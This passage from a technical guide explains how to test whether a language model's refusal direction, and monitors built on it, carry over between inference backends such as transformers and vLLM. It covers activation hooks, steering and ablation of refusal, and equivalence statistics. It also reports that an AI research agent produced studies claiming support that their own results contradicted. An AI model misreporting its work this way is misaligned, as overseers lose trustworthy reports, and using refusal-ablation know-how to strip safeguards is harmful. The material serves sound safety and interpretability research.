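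Pape and colleagues compared the backends' activations after every layer to find the source of the remaining differences. No single layer was responsible. Small differences built up from layer to layer until they changed the most probable token. This comparison is the study's most direct evidence about what happens inside the model, but it measures only the overall similarity of activations, not how much of the drift lies along a refusal direction or any other direction that affects behaviour.

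### Three small models in five frameworks

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. It compared a baseline, a direct call to Hugging Face transformers, with Hugging Face's pipeline tool, LangChain (which adds another layer on top of that pipeline), vLLM and Ollama. The table gives the average change in score from the baseline under greedy decoding, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number in brackets is how many of 11 metrics changed significantly.

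| Framework | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.000 (0) | 0.000 (0) | 0.000 (0) |
| LangChain | 0.049 (6) | 0.002 (2) | 0.009 (8) |
| vLLM | 0.001 (0) | 0.000 (0) | 0.025 (10) |
| Ollama | 0.055 (9) | 0.010 (4) | 0.011 (7) |

For Llama, LangChain changed the scores almost as much as Ollama did, even though it used the same in-memory copy of the model as the reference, with the same weights and arithmetic. This shows how much prompt handling can matter. The cause of Ollama's changes is harder to identify because it used both a converted copy of the weights and its own prompt handling.

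vLLM matched the reference for Llama and Gemma but differed for Qwen on 10 of the 11 metrics. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's attention kernels, which round differently. They did not test this by changing the kernels alone. Their account of the precision is also inconsistent, since the methods section gives FP16 for both backends and the results section gives BF16. A mismatch between the two formats could change many answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), TinyLlama gave identical outputs in BF16 and FP16 for only 41% of prompts, although repeated BF16 runs always agreed. But a mismatch would probably have affected Llama and Gemma too.

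The repetition penalty is another possible cause. According to the study's list of default settings, Hugging Face applies a penalty of 1.1 to Qwen and vLLM applies none, while neither applies one to Llama or Gemma. The greedy test fixed the temperature, seed and answer length, but its description does not mention the penalty. If the researchers left it at its default, Hugging Face and vLLM used different decoding rules only for Qwen, the one model whose scores differed.

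The study's effect sizes offer some support for this. They run from 0, when answers improve and worsen equally often, to 1, when every change goes the same way. Qwen's effect size in vLLM was 0.38, and rounding alone would not obviously favour one direction. In a second test, which used random sampling and set the penalty to 1.1 in every backend, the effect size fell to 0.20. But eight metrics still differed significantly, so the penalty is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Repeating the greedy test with matched penalties would show how much of the difference the kernels might explain.

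Masoudian and colleagues also estimate that the backend itself accounts for about 39% of the variance between backends under default settings, and that sampling and default parameters account for the rest. The 39% includes the effects of LangChain's changes to the prompt and Ollama's converted weights, so it is not an estimate of numerical drift.

### Comparisons that control the prompt or the precision

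*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), a study of how models treat the special markers in chat formats, provides a cleaner comparison of transformers and vLLM. It used identical token sequences and greedy decoding in both backends, which rules out a hidden change to the prompt. On 200 harmful test cases, the researchers measured how much a safety outcome depended on how the markers were encoded. The difference was 55.0 points in transformers and 55.2 in vLLM for Llama-3.1-8B, 55.0 and 55.7 for Seed-OSS-36B, 8.0 and 12.0 for Qwen3-8B, and 15.0 and 18.3 for Qwen3-32B.

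All four effects kept their sign, and the two large ones hardly changed. But switching backends made the effect for Qwen3-8B 50% larger. Each figure is a difference between two rates, so if vLLM had raised both equally, this test would not have shown it.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, changed one part of the software at a time while running Qwen2.5-7B on 500 ordinary questions. Switching between a fused attention kernel and a simpler unfused version changed the most probable next token on 8% of prompts in BF16. Processing a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed it on 1%. Researchers often need the unfused version to inspect attention weights, so their choice of kernel may affect results more than batching on a busy server does. The changes were concentrated on prompts where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Wu and Xu suggest that prompts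 on the border between refusal and compliance would be similarly vulnerable, but they did not test refusal.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines an internal direction linked to a model giving in to the user. In a preliminary check, the researchers ran one model at three precisions and labelled its behaviour in each test episode. The labels matched those from FP32 in 88.4% of episodes for BF16 and 89.6% for FP16. Both were below the 95% the researchers had required in advance, so they ran the whole study in FP32. If refusal labels are equally sensitive to precision, precision alone could explain a five-point difference between two backends.

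*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that changing the precision can flip a model's safety behaviour. Its researchers searched specifically for inputs that cause this, so its rates do not apply to ordinary prompts.

### Interpreting a changed refusal rate

A different refusal rate on a new backend does not by itself show that the refusal mechanism has changed. The table lists possible causes of the difference and how each would affect a refusal score measured at the end of the prompt, before the model generates any text.

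| What changed | Example | Effect on the refusal rate | Effect on the refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An extra beginning-of-sequence token | Can change it | Can change it, because the model receives different input |
| Decoding rule | A repetition penalty | Can change it | None |
| Answer length | vLLM's default limit of 16 tokens | Can make a harmful answer look harmless, because it stops too early | None |
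| Arithmetic | A different attention kernel | Can change it on borderline prompts | Usually a small shift |
| Weights | A quantised or converted file | Can change it | Can shift it in a consistent direction |

DeepSeek's lower attack success rate in Ollama could come from one or more of the first four causes. Only the last two would suggest that the model computes refusal differently for the same prompt. An unchanged refusal rate is also inconclusive. Llama's rate was 2% in every backend, but its refusal scores could have changed without crossing the point at which the model starts to comply.

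### No direct test of a refusal direction

Neither of the two large backend studies measured a refusal direction. No published study appears to have estimated one in a research backend and then tested it in a serving engine such as vLLM.

In the closest result, which concerns emotions, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) estimated vectors for 21 emotions in Llama 3.2 3B using both TransformerLens and Hugging Face transformers. At matching layers, the two sets of vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.999998. This is good evidence that a direction can stay nearly the same when the research software changes. However, neither program is built for fast serving, and emotion vectors may be more or less stable than refusal directions.

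Jeong found much less agreement after changing the precision of the weights. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, he compared the pattern of similarities among the emotion vectors in FP16 with the pattern in an eight-bit version. The correlation was 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama. However, these vectors came from activations partway through text the models wrote, and the two versions of a model may have written different text. Vectors from the end of a fixed prompt would avoid this problem.

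Tests are lacking partly for practical reasons. Standard vLLM does not let users read or change important internal states, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which introduces a plug-in that does. Even when users can access these states, the values do not always correspond one to one across backends. For example, *Ekka* (2026), a tool for diagnosing errors in inference software, has to join three separate attention outputs from Hugging Face before comparing them with the single merged output in vLLM.

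Rounding alone should barely rotate a refusal direction, and in most of the backends Pape and colleagues tested, the probability of the chosen token typically differed from that in transformers by less than 1% before the outputs diverged. A direction that controls refusal in transformers therefore very likely has some effect in vLLM at the same precision. A monitor's threshold set in transformers is less certain to work in vLLM.

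### How often papers name their backend

Readers often cannot tell which backend produced a published result. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026. They then used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers from five major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight text models themselves. Of the 2,257 that did not link to code, only 820 (36%) named the backend.

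Most of the other papers linked to a GitHub repository. Of these 6,098 repositories, 3,860 (63%) included a file that specified the software environment, 1,778 contained code but no such file, and 460 were empty, deleted or without source code. An environment file isn't always enough to rebuild the original setup, because it may list a program without its version. In some repositories without one, the code may still show which backend was used.

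The automated search was fairly reliable. The researchers manually checked 50 papers per stage and agreed with 88% of its decisions about relevance, 96% about code links and 94% about backends.

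## Repeating the measurement in a second backend

A test of a refusal direction in a second backend can fail for reasons unrelated to refusal. The researcher may have loaded a different file, sent different tokens or read the wrong vector. The procedure below checks for these faults, starting with the simplest. A failure at any step makes later results hard to interpret, so it is best to fix it before going on.

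| Step | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that both backends use the same weights at the same precision | A quantised, converted or outdated model file |
| 2. Compare the token IDs that reach the model | A different chat template or an extra special token |
| 3. Run prefill only | Activations that differ because the generated text differs |
| 4. Match the hook points | Reading a different quantity in each backend |
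| 5. Repeat the run within each backend | Ordinary noise that looks like a backend effect |
| 6. Compare both backends with a higher-precision run | Unusually large numerical errors in one backend |
| 7. Generate text | Different decoding settings |

### Weights, tokens and prefill

To confirm that the weight files match, the researcher can compare their checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file does. A backend can convert the weights to another precision as it loads them, so the researcher should also check the number format in memory. vLLM's code for Llama models merges the attention component's query, key and value matrices into one matrix and two of the MLP's matrices into another, so the researcher has to split them before comparing the loaded weights directly.

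Two backends can turn the same prompt text into different token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens in the model's vocabulary. In one case, Ollama added a second beginning-of-sequence token. The simplest solution is to tokenise each prompt once and give both backends the same IDs. vLLM's built-in tool for extracting activations saves the IDs alongside the activations, so the researcher can check what the model received.

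During prefill, both backends process the same tokens, so diverging text cannot cause differences in the activations. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) recommends limiting the output to one token, because vLLM's tool saves activations only for the prompt. Those activations are enough to compute a refusal direction, which usually uses activations from the end of the prompt.

The researcher also has to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into parts. Schmitt-Ulms describes a design that supports chunked prefill, but according to vLLM's documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, it is incompatible with extraction. Instructions for one version of vLLM may therefore not work in another, so the researcher should record the exact version used in a replication.

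### Tools for reading activations in vLLM

By 2026, researchers had at least four ways to read activations from vLLM, and two of them can also change activations.

| Tool | What it reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's built-in extraction | The state after chosen layers, for prompt tokens only | Nothing |
| vLLM-Lens | The residual stream at chosen layers | Adds vectors at chosen layers and token positions |
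| vLLM Hook | The state after chosen layers, and attention queries and keys | Steers chosen layers |
| DMI | The residual stream, attention and MLP values, normalised activations and output scores, for prompt and generated tokens | Nothing |

The built-in extraction is the easiest to start with because it needs no extra package. It reuses a part of vLLM that normally passes activations to a small draft model, which speeds up generation by guessing the next tokens. The files can be large. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

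Cooney's *vLLM-lens* handles only the residual stream, and other hook points require changes to its source code. It can apply different steering vectors to different requests in the same batch. *vLLM Hook v1* describes IBM's plug-in, which lets users write their own code for capturing or changing activations. Steering can also be faster with the plug-in. Ko and Chen (2026) report in *vLLM.hook*, slides for an ICML 2026 event, that a steering example with Phi-3-mini took about 25 seconds in Hugging Face transformers and under 3 seconds in vLLM.

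DMI reads the widest range of values. Its developers captured 37 tensors (arrays of numbers) per request from Qwen3-4B with vLLM's built-in extraction, and about 438 per forward pass with DMI, according to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*. DMI also works in Hugging Face transformers, so a researcher can use the same tool in both backends.

Reading an activation can change the model's output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested this by running Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM with and without DMI's hooks. Hooks on the residual stream and the MLP left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the attention queries and keys changed it in BF16 but not in FP32. A hook forces the backend to write a value to memory, which can round a number that would otherwise stay in FP32 until the next operation. Attention scores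 were not available because the fused attention kernel never stores them.

### Published comparisons with a reference

None of these four tools appears to have a published comparison of its activations with those from Hugging Face transformers. Yu and colleagues compared vLLM with itself, and so did IBM. IBM's project page, *vLLM.hook*, describes the plug-in's activations as "numerically equivalent" to those from vLLM's built-in extraction. That makes an error in the plug-in less likely, but both sets of activations come from vLLM, so comparing them would not show how vLLM differs from transformers. Ko and Chen compared vLLM and transformers only by running time.

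Schmitt-Ulms gives small mismatches between transformers and vLLM as one reason for building the extraction tool, but reports no figures for them. In the forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user reports that the two backends can give quite different token probabilities. The user compared only outputs, and their own script could have caused the difference. Pape and colleagues compared activations across backends, but not along any particular direction. Researchers who want to move a refusal direction into vLLM therefore have to compare activations along that direction themselves.

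Some hardware makers publish procedures for comparing outputs. The documentation for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, describes a test that plots the relative difference in token scores and shows whether both runs rank the same token first. It also identifies cases where the top two scores are less than one rounding step apart, so a changed token may not indicate a fault. Running the same test at the last prompt token is a useful addition to comparing activations.

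### Measures of agreement

Let h_A and h_B be the activations for the same prompt, layer and token in backends A and B. Two measures describe how closely they agree:

relative error = ‖h_B − h_A‖ / ‖h_A‖

cosine similarity = (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖)

If h_B points the same way as h_A but is twice as long, their cosine similarity is 1 but the relative error is 100%. This combination suggests that one backend has rescaled the vector.

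Cosine similarity and relative error can both miss differences in small entries when one entry is very large. For example, (1000, 3, 4) and (1000, −3, −4) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995 and a relative error of 1%, even though their last two entries have opposite signs. If refusal depended on those two entries, the backends would give opposite results. The researcher therefore also needs to measure refusal directly.

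One is the cosine similarity between r_A and r_B, the refusal directions estimated in each backend from the same prompts. Another is class separation, which shows how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along a direction:

separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of scores within each group

The spread is the standard deviation. In an invented example, the mean scores in A are 12 and 2 with a spread of 2, so the separation is 5. With the same direction in B, the means are 11.5 and 2.5 and the spread is still 2, so the separation is 4.5. Using r_A in both backends shows how much separation a monitor built in A would lose in B. The means are also worth reporting because a uniform shift in the scores does not change the separation.

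### Hook points that do not match

The most misleading mismatch in vLLM comes from how it stores a layer's output. In vLLM's Llama code, each layer returns two tensors: the MLP's output and the residual stream from before the MLP. The next layer adds them together in its normalisation step. If the stream before the MLP is (10, 4) and the MLP's output is (1, −2), the residual stream after the layer is (11, 2), but a hook that takes only the first tensor reads (1, −2). A researcher who compared that tensor with the full residual stream from transformers would find very poor agreement, even if both backends worked perfectly.

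This mistake affects reading and steering differently. Adding a vector to the first tensor still has the correct effect, because the next layer sums the two tensors. Ablating the direction there would miss what earlier layers contributed, so ablation would look weaker in vLLM than in transformers. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the direction is sufficient for refusal in both backends but necessary in only one.

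Normalisation causes similar problems. In Llama, it comes before the attention component and the MLP, so their outputs go straight into the residual stream. OLMo 2 instead normalises after each component, according to Hugging Face's notes on the model. If a component's output is (6, 8), normalisation without learned scaling turns it into about (0.85, 1.13), which then enters the stream. A hook on the component reads the first vector, while a hook on the normalisation step reads the second. Each prompt's vector shrinks by a different factor, so the difference in means at one hook may also have a different direction from the one at the other.

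The last layer needs a separate check. vLLM's built-in extraction returns its state without the model's final normalisation. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the last entry in the list of hidden states does not always match the model's final hidden state, because some models normalise or otherwise process that state before returning it. The researcher can compare vLLM's vector with the transformers state, with and without the final normalisation applied to vLLM's vector, to see which version matches. For refusal, it is often simpler to leave out the last layer, since Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of layers when they chose their directions.

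Layer numbers can also differ by one between backends. In vLLM's extraction, the state after the last layer of a 36-layer model is numbered 36, but software that counts layers from zero may number it 35. Adjacent layers often have similar activations, so a cosine similarity of 0.95 could come from comparing the wrong pair. The researcher can check by comparing each layer in one backend with several neighbouring layers in the other. The correct pair should agree much better than the rest.

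Even at the right layer, a hook can return the activation of the wrong token. vLLM combines tokens from several requests in one pass, and *vLLM-lens* uses the boundaries between requests to match rows to prompts. A hand-written hook that takes the last row would get the end of whichever prompt came last. With prefix caching, the backend returns rows only for the uncached part of a prompt, so row 10 may not correspond to token 10. *Hidden states*, from the documentation for the caching library LMCache, includes an offset to correct for this, and turning prefix caching off avoids the problem.

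The pattern of errors across layers helps identify their cause. Rounding differences usually build up gradually, as Pape and colleagues observed. Large errors from the start suggest that the tokens or weights differ, while a large error only at the last layer suggests a difference in the final normalisation. If the error jumps at a middle layer and stays high, that layer's computation probably differs between the backends.

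### Libraries that rewrite the weights

A library for analysing models can change the activations without changing the model's predictions. Many normalisation steps multiply each entry by a learned scale before passing the vector to the next component. If n is the vector before scaling, g the list of scales and W the component's first weight matrix, then

W(g ⊙ n) = (W · diag(g)) n

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and diag(g) is a matrix with g along its diagonal. The library can therefore move the scales into the weight matrix, which researchers call folding. With n = (2, 1) and g = (0.5, 3), a hook after the original scaling step reads (1, 3), but after folding it reads (2, 1). The next component computes the same result in both cases, apart from rounding.

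Another change, called centring, subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes. For example, a refusal direction with three entries, (3, 1, 2), has a mean of 2, so centring turns it into (1, −1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the original. The change would usually be much smaller in a real model, where the mean of a direction's entries is often close to zero. Centring doesn't affect predictions if the model's normalisation steps subtract the mean anyway, but it would change the predictions of Llama and Qwen, whose normalisation doesn't.

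The older TransformerLens loader applied folding and centring by default. Version 3.0 makes them optional and wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of rebuilding it, so with both turned off, its activations should match the original model's. A direction from an older notebook may have come from rewritten weights, so the researcher should estimate it again before testing it in vLLM.

According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, token scores no longer match Hugging Face's after folding. The predictions can still be the same. For example, one default change shifts all the token scores at a position by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities. The library also has a setting that keeps its hook names without changing the weights. If a mismatch disappears with this setting, the weight changes caused it.

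### Noise and the higher-precision reference

To measure each backend's noise, the researcher should repeat the run while changing what normally changes during serving, such as the other prompts in the batch. Running the same batch twice could give identical activations and make the noise look like zero, when activations on a busier server would vary much more.

The next comparison is with a third run, which uses the same weights in FP32. FP32 can represent every BF16 value exactly, so the conversion does not change the weights. This run is only a reference, and A and B should still use the same precision as each other. The table shows invented relative errors at one layer.

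| Comparison | Relative error |
|---|---|
| A with itself, in different batches | 0.1% |
| B with itself, in different batches | 0.2% |
| A with B | 0.7% |
| A with the FP32 reference | 0.5% |
| B with the FP32 reference | 0.5% |

The difference between A and B is several times larger than the noise within either one, so it is a real backend effect. Both are 0.5% from the reference, and two independent errors of that size would produce a difference of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7%, between them. The backends appear to round differently but to be equally accurate. If B were 3% from the reference and A still 0.5%, the researcher should look for a fault or a lower-precision operation in B.

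The FP32 reference usually runs in one of the two backends, most often transformers. If that backend implements part of the model incorrectly, the reference will contain the same mistake, and the other backend will seem to be at fault. A higher-precision run can therefore identify rounding errors but not which implementation is correct. To determine that, the researcher needs the developer's own code or a third backend.

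### Exchanging directions between backends

Once the activations agree, the researcher can test whether the direction has the same effect in both backends. The researcher scales r_A and r_B to the same length, then adds each one in both A and B while the model answers harmless prompts, keeping the layer, token position and strength the same. The strength should be moderate so that differences between the directions remain visible.

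The table gives invented refusal rates on harmless prompts for five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | No steering, A | No steering, B | r_A in A | r_A in B | r_B in A | r_B in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect in both backends | 4% | 4% | 70% | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Moved direction | 4% | 4% | 70% | 25% | 23% | 68% |
| Faulty reading in B | 4% | 4% | 70% | 69% | 5% | 4% |
| Faulty steering in B | 4% | 5% | 70% | 5% | 69% | 4% |
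| Different decoding in B | 4% | 12% | 70% | 82% | 69% | 81% |

If the direction has moved, each backend responds to its own direction but much less to the other's. One measure of this is the average for the backends' own directions minus the average for exchanged directions. In the second row, it is (70 + 68)/2 − (25 + 23)/2 = 45 percentage points. In the other rows, it is between 0 and 1.5 points.

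If the hook in B reads the wrong activations, r_B fails in both backends and r_A works in both. Reading only the MLP's output in vLLM could cause this pattern, because steering there still works. If the code that adds the vector in B is broken, both directions work in A and neither works in B. This could happen with an ordinary PyTorch hook, which runs only when vLLM executes the model step by step. If vLLM replays a recorded CUDA graph instead, the hook may never run, and the model will answer as if unsteered.

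A decoding difference changes the refusal rate in B even without steering, and both directions still work. To confirm that decoding is the cause, the researcher can compare the probability of typical refusal openings in the two backends after prefill, before the decoding rules apply. If these probabilities match but the refusal rates differ, the cause is probably a setting such as a repetition penalty or length limit.

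The exchange test is not sensitive to small rotations, so cosine similarity and class separation are better measures of them. If the angle between the two directions is θ, adding one of them moves the activation along the other by cos θ times the vector's length. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the exchanged direction still moves the activation 95% as far along the original direction, and the refusal rate may hardly change. At 0.5, it moves the activation only half as far. If r_A and r_B are almost parallel, a large drop after the exchange therefore suggests an error in the code.

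A faulty hook point can also look like a moved direction. Suppose the researcher reads and steers the residual stream in A, but does both after a normalisation step in B. The direction from B could work well at its own hook point and poorly in A, and the direction from A could fail in B, even though both backends compute refusal in the same way. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish a faulty hook point from a moved direction, but comparing the activations can, because the vectors from the two hook points would have very different lengths.

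## Deciding whether the finding replicated and reporting it

Refusal rates will rarely match exactly across models or backends, so the researcher has to decide which differences matter. The researcher cannot conclude that two models differ just because an effect is significant in only one of them, or that they are the same just because the difference between them is not significant.

### Significant in one model but not in another

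Suppose removing the refusal direction lowers refusals by 28 percentage points in model A and by 13 points in model B, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points. If removing the direction had no effect, the probability of a result at least this far from zero (the p-value) would be 0.005 for A and 0.19 for B. A researcher might therefore report that removing the direction lowers refusals in A but not in B.

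But the two effects differ by 15 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The difference could easily be noise (p = 0.29), and its 95% interval runs from about −13 to 43 points. Gelman uses nearly the same figures to illustrate this mistake in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (2016). He and Hal Stern had described it in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

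The researcher should instead estimate the difference between the effects and give its interval. If both models answered the same prompts, the researcher can calculate the difference for each prompt, which usually gives a narrower interval. Before comparing the effects, it is best to subtract the effect of a random direction in each model.

Testing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. Six models and two backends give 12 tests. If the direction had no effect in any of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Masoudian and colleagues handled this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 2 × 0.05/12, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as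 significant, along with all the smaller ones. A claim that the effect appears in every model does not need this correction, because it requires every test to be significant.

### A paired comparison of two backends

Suppose a researcher runs the same model on 100 prompts in backends A and B and gets these results:

| | Refused in B | Answered in B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in A | 60 | 7 |
| Answered in A | 3 | 30 |

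The refusal rate is 67% in A and 63% in B. The exact McNemar test uses only the 10 prompts on which the backends disagree. If neither backend tends to refuse more, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 is

p = 2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 0.34

so the difference is not significant. What matters is how lopsided the disagreements are, not only how many prompts there are. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with just 20 items, in which the disagreements split 8 to 1. The same calculation then gives p = 0.04.

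A p-value of 0.34 does not show that the backends are equivalent. For that, the researcher needs an interval for the difference. With b = 7, c = 3 and N = 100,

difference = (b − c)/N = 0.04

standard error = √[((b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²) / N] = 0.031

The approximate 90% interval is 0.04 ± 1.645 × 0.031, or about −1.2 to 9.2 percentage points. B might refuse anywhere from slightly more often than A to 9 points less often.

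Suppose the researcher had decided beforehand that differences of less than 5 points do not matter. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out differences of +5 points or more and the other to rule out differences of −5 points or less. Running each at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5. Here the interval extends to 9.2, so the researcher has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

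Inconclusive results are common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) analysed 1,707 published comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, 69% of the comparisons for older models and 78% for newer ones showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

Pairing the prompts makes the interval much narrower because it removes the variation between easy and hard prompts from the standard error. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples would have given a standard error of 6.7 points instead of 3.1.

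A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages on McNemar tests, but by no more than 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

As in the benchmark comparisons of backends, the net difference does not show changes that cancel out. In the example above, the rates differ by 4 points, but the backends disagree on 10% of the prompts. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the original and compressed models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of them the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right. A developer whose monitor has to flag particular prompts needs to know the disagreement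 rate as well as the net difference.

### Setting the margin beforehand

The margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart, and also reports results for 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters.

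A refusal study can choose its margin by similar reasoning. If removing the refusal direction typically lowers the refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points, a 5-point difference between backends is at most a tenth of that effect. A threshold-based monitor may need a smaller margin.

Repeated runs show how small a margin is realistic. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark items in vLLM. An identical second run changed whether the answer was correct on 1.31% of the items, and switching to Hugging Face transformers changed it on 2.76%. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points in both cases. The 7% change between two runs of the same Gemma model suggests that refusal may be less stable. With that much variation, testing a 5-point margin would require several runs per backend.

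The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the loss (prediction error) of ten pairs of models. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with 0.03. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the data can therefore choose the conclusion. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

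If no margin was set, the researcher can still report the narrowest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the backend example, that margin would be 9.2 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. One of its replications, on a Mistral model, ruled out only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, so it counts that result as inconclusive.

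The margin also determines how many prompts the study needs. Singh uses the formula

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

where d is the share of prompts on which the backends disagree and m is the margin. For d = 0.10 and m = 0.05, this gives 248 prompts. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

Singh intends the formula to give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero, but it accounts for the interval crossing only one end of the margin. Because the interval can cross either end, 248 prompts give only about a 60% chance. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the number of prompts needed to 343. If the true difference were 2 points, the researcher would need nearly 700.

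### Uncertainty over prompts and over models

The intervals above describe only how results might vary with new prompts from the same source, not with new models. Running 10,000 more prompts through five architectures would give precise results for those five but no information about a sixth.

For a claim about architectures in general, each architecture is one observation. Suppose a researcher draws five architectures independently and at random, and the direction passes both causal tests in all five. If the true success rate is p, the chance of five successes is p⁵. Setting p⁵ equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on p of 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. The table gives the bound for other results.

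| Successes | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 13 of 13 | 79% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Arditi and colleagues found both effects in 13 of 13 models, which would give a lower bound of 79% if the models were independent. But the models came from only four families. Counting each family once gives four successes out of four and a lower bound of 47%. Both bounds apply only to dense transformers.

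Even these bounds may be too optimistic, because researchers tend to choose models that are popular, small enough to run and supported by their tools, rather than choosing at random. Singh makes a similar point about his comparisons, many of which exist only because someone chose to submit both versions of a model to a public leaderboard. If refusal directions are easier to find in well-supported models, the success rate among all models could be below the calculated bound.

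Models from different developers also train on much of the same web text, and some train on other models' answers. If this overlap caused all five models to succeed or fail together, they would count as a single observation, and the lower bound would be 5%. Nobody knows how strong this dependence is for refusal, so it is safer to report the number of models, families and architectures separately than to give one general success rate.

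Prompts can be dependent too. Ten paraphrases of one request provide less information than ten different requests. When resampling the data to estimate uncertainty, the researcher should keep related prompts together, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does with its paired items.

### What each pattern of results means

In the table below, an effect is present if it meets the criteria the researcher set in advance, such as Leung's minimum changes in the refusal rate. It is absent if the interval rules out an effect that large.

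| Result | Conclusion | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Present in every model and backend | The causal claim holds for the tested models, though the size and location of the effect may differ | Test a new architecture with the same procedure and criteria |
| Absent in one architecture on every backend | The backend is an unlikely cause; architecture, training and prompt format remain possible | Check the template and search all hook points again, then train two architectures on the same data and compare them |
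| Absent on one backend for every model | That backend probably has a fault or a different setting | Compare token IDs and activations, then exchange directions between backends |
| Present at a different site | The causal claim holds, but the claim about location fails | Fix the new site and test it on unused prompts, alongside the original site |
| Untestable because the model rarely refuses | No evidence for or against the mechanism | Train the same base model to refuse, then repeat both causal tests |
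| Interval includes both zero and a large effect | Inconclusive | Calculate the required sample size and run more prompts |

When an effect is missing on every backend, the researcher may have made the same mistake on all of them, such as leaving out the chat format, which happened in the early RWKV-6 test.

A failure on one backend can look like a property of the model. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 39 points lower than the original in vLLM. The paired test showed that the difference was far too large to be chance, but not what caused it. When they checked the same 4-bit model in transformers, the drop was much smaller, so they suspected a bug in vLLM.

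An effect may also be missing for only one combination of model and backend, much as only Qwen's scores changed in vLLM. The researcher should then check settings that differ by model before attributing the missing effect to the model or the backend as a whole.

### Checking studies by running their code

Good statistics do not help if the code doesn't do what the paper describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that evaluates interpretability studies by running them. It checks whether the conclusions match the results, repeats the experiments without access to the original report, and tests the findings on new models or data. The team applied it to 30 studies, of which 20 were produced by an AI research agent and 10 were code repositories from human researchers.

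One of the AI-generated studies claimed to have found the circuit, or group of components, that a model uses to recognise unanswerable questions. The study's own control contradicted this claim, because ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Another concluded that its work "strongly supports" a proposed circuit, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original performance, which means that it slightly favoured the wrong answer.

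Other problems appeared only when the agent inspected or ran the code. One AI-generated study reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it was calculated from only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. Among the human repositories, one lacked the code for two reported experiments and another contained a notebook that would not open.

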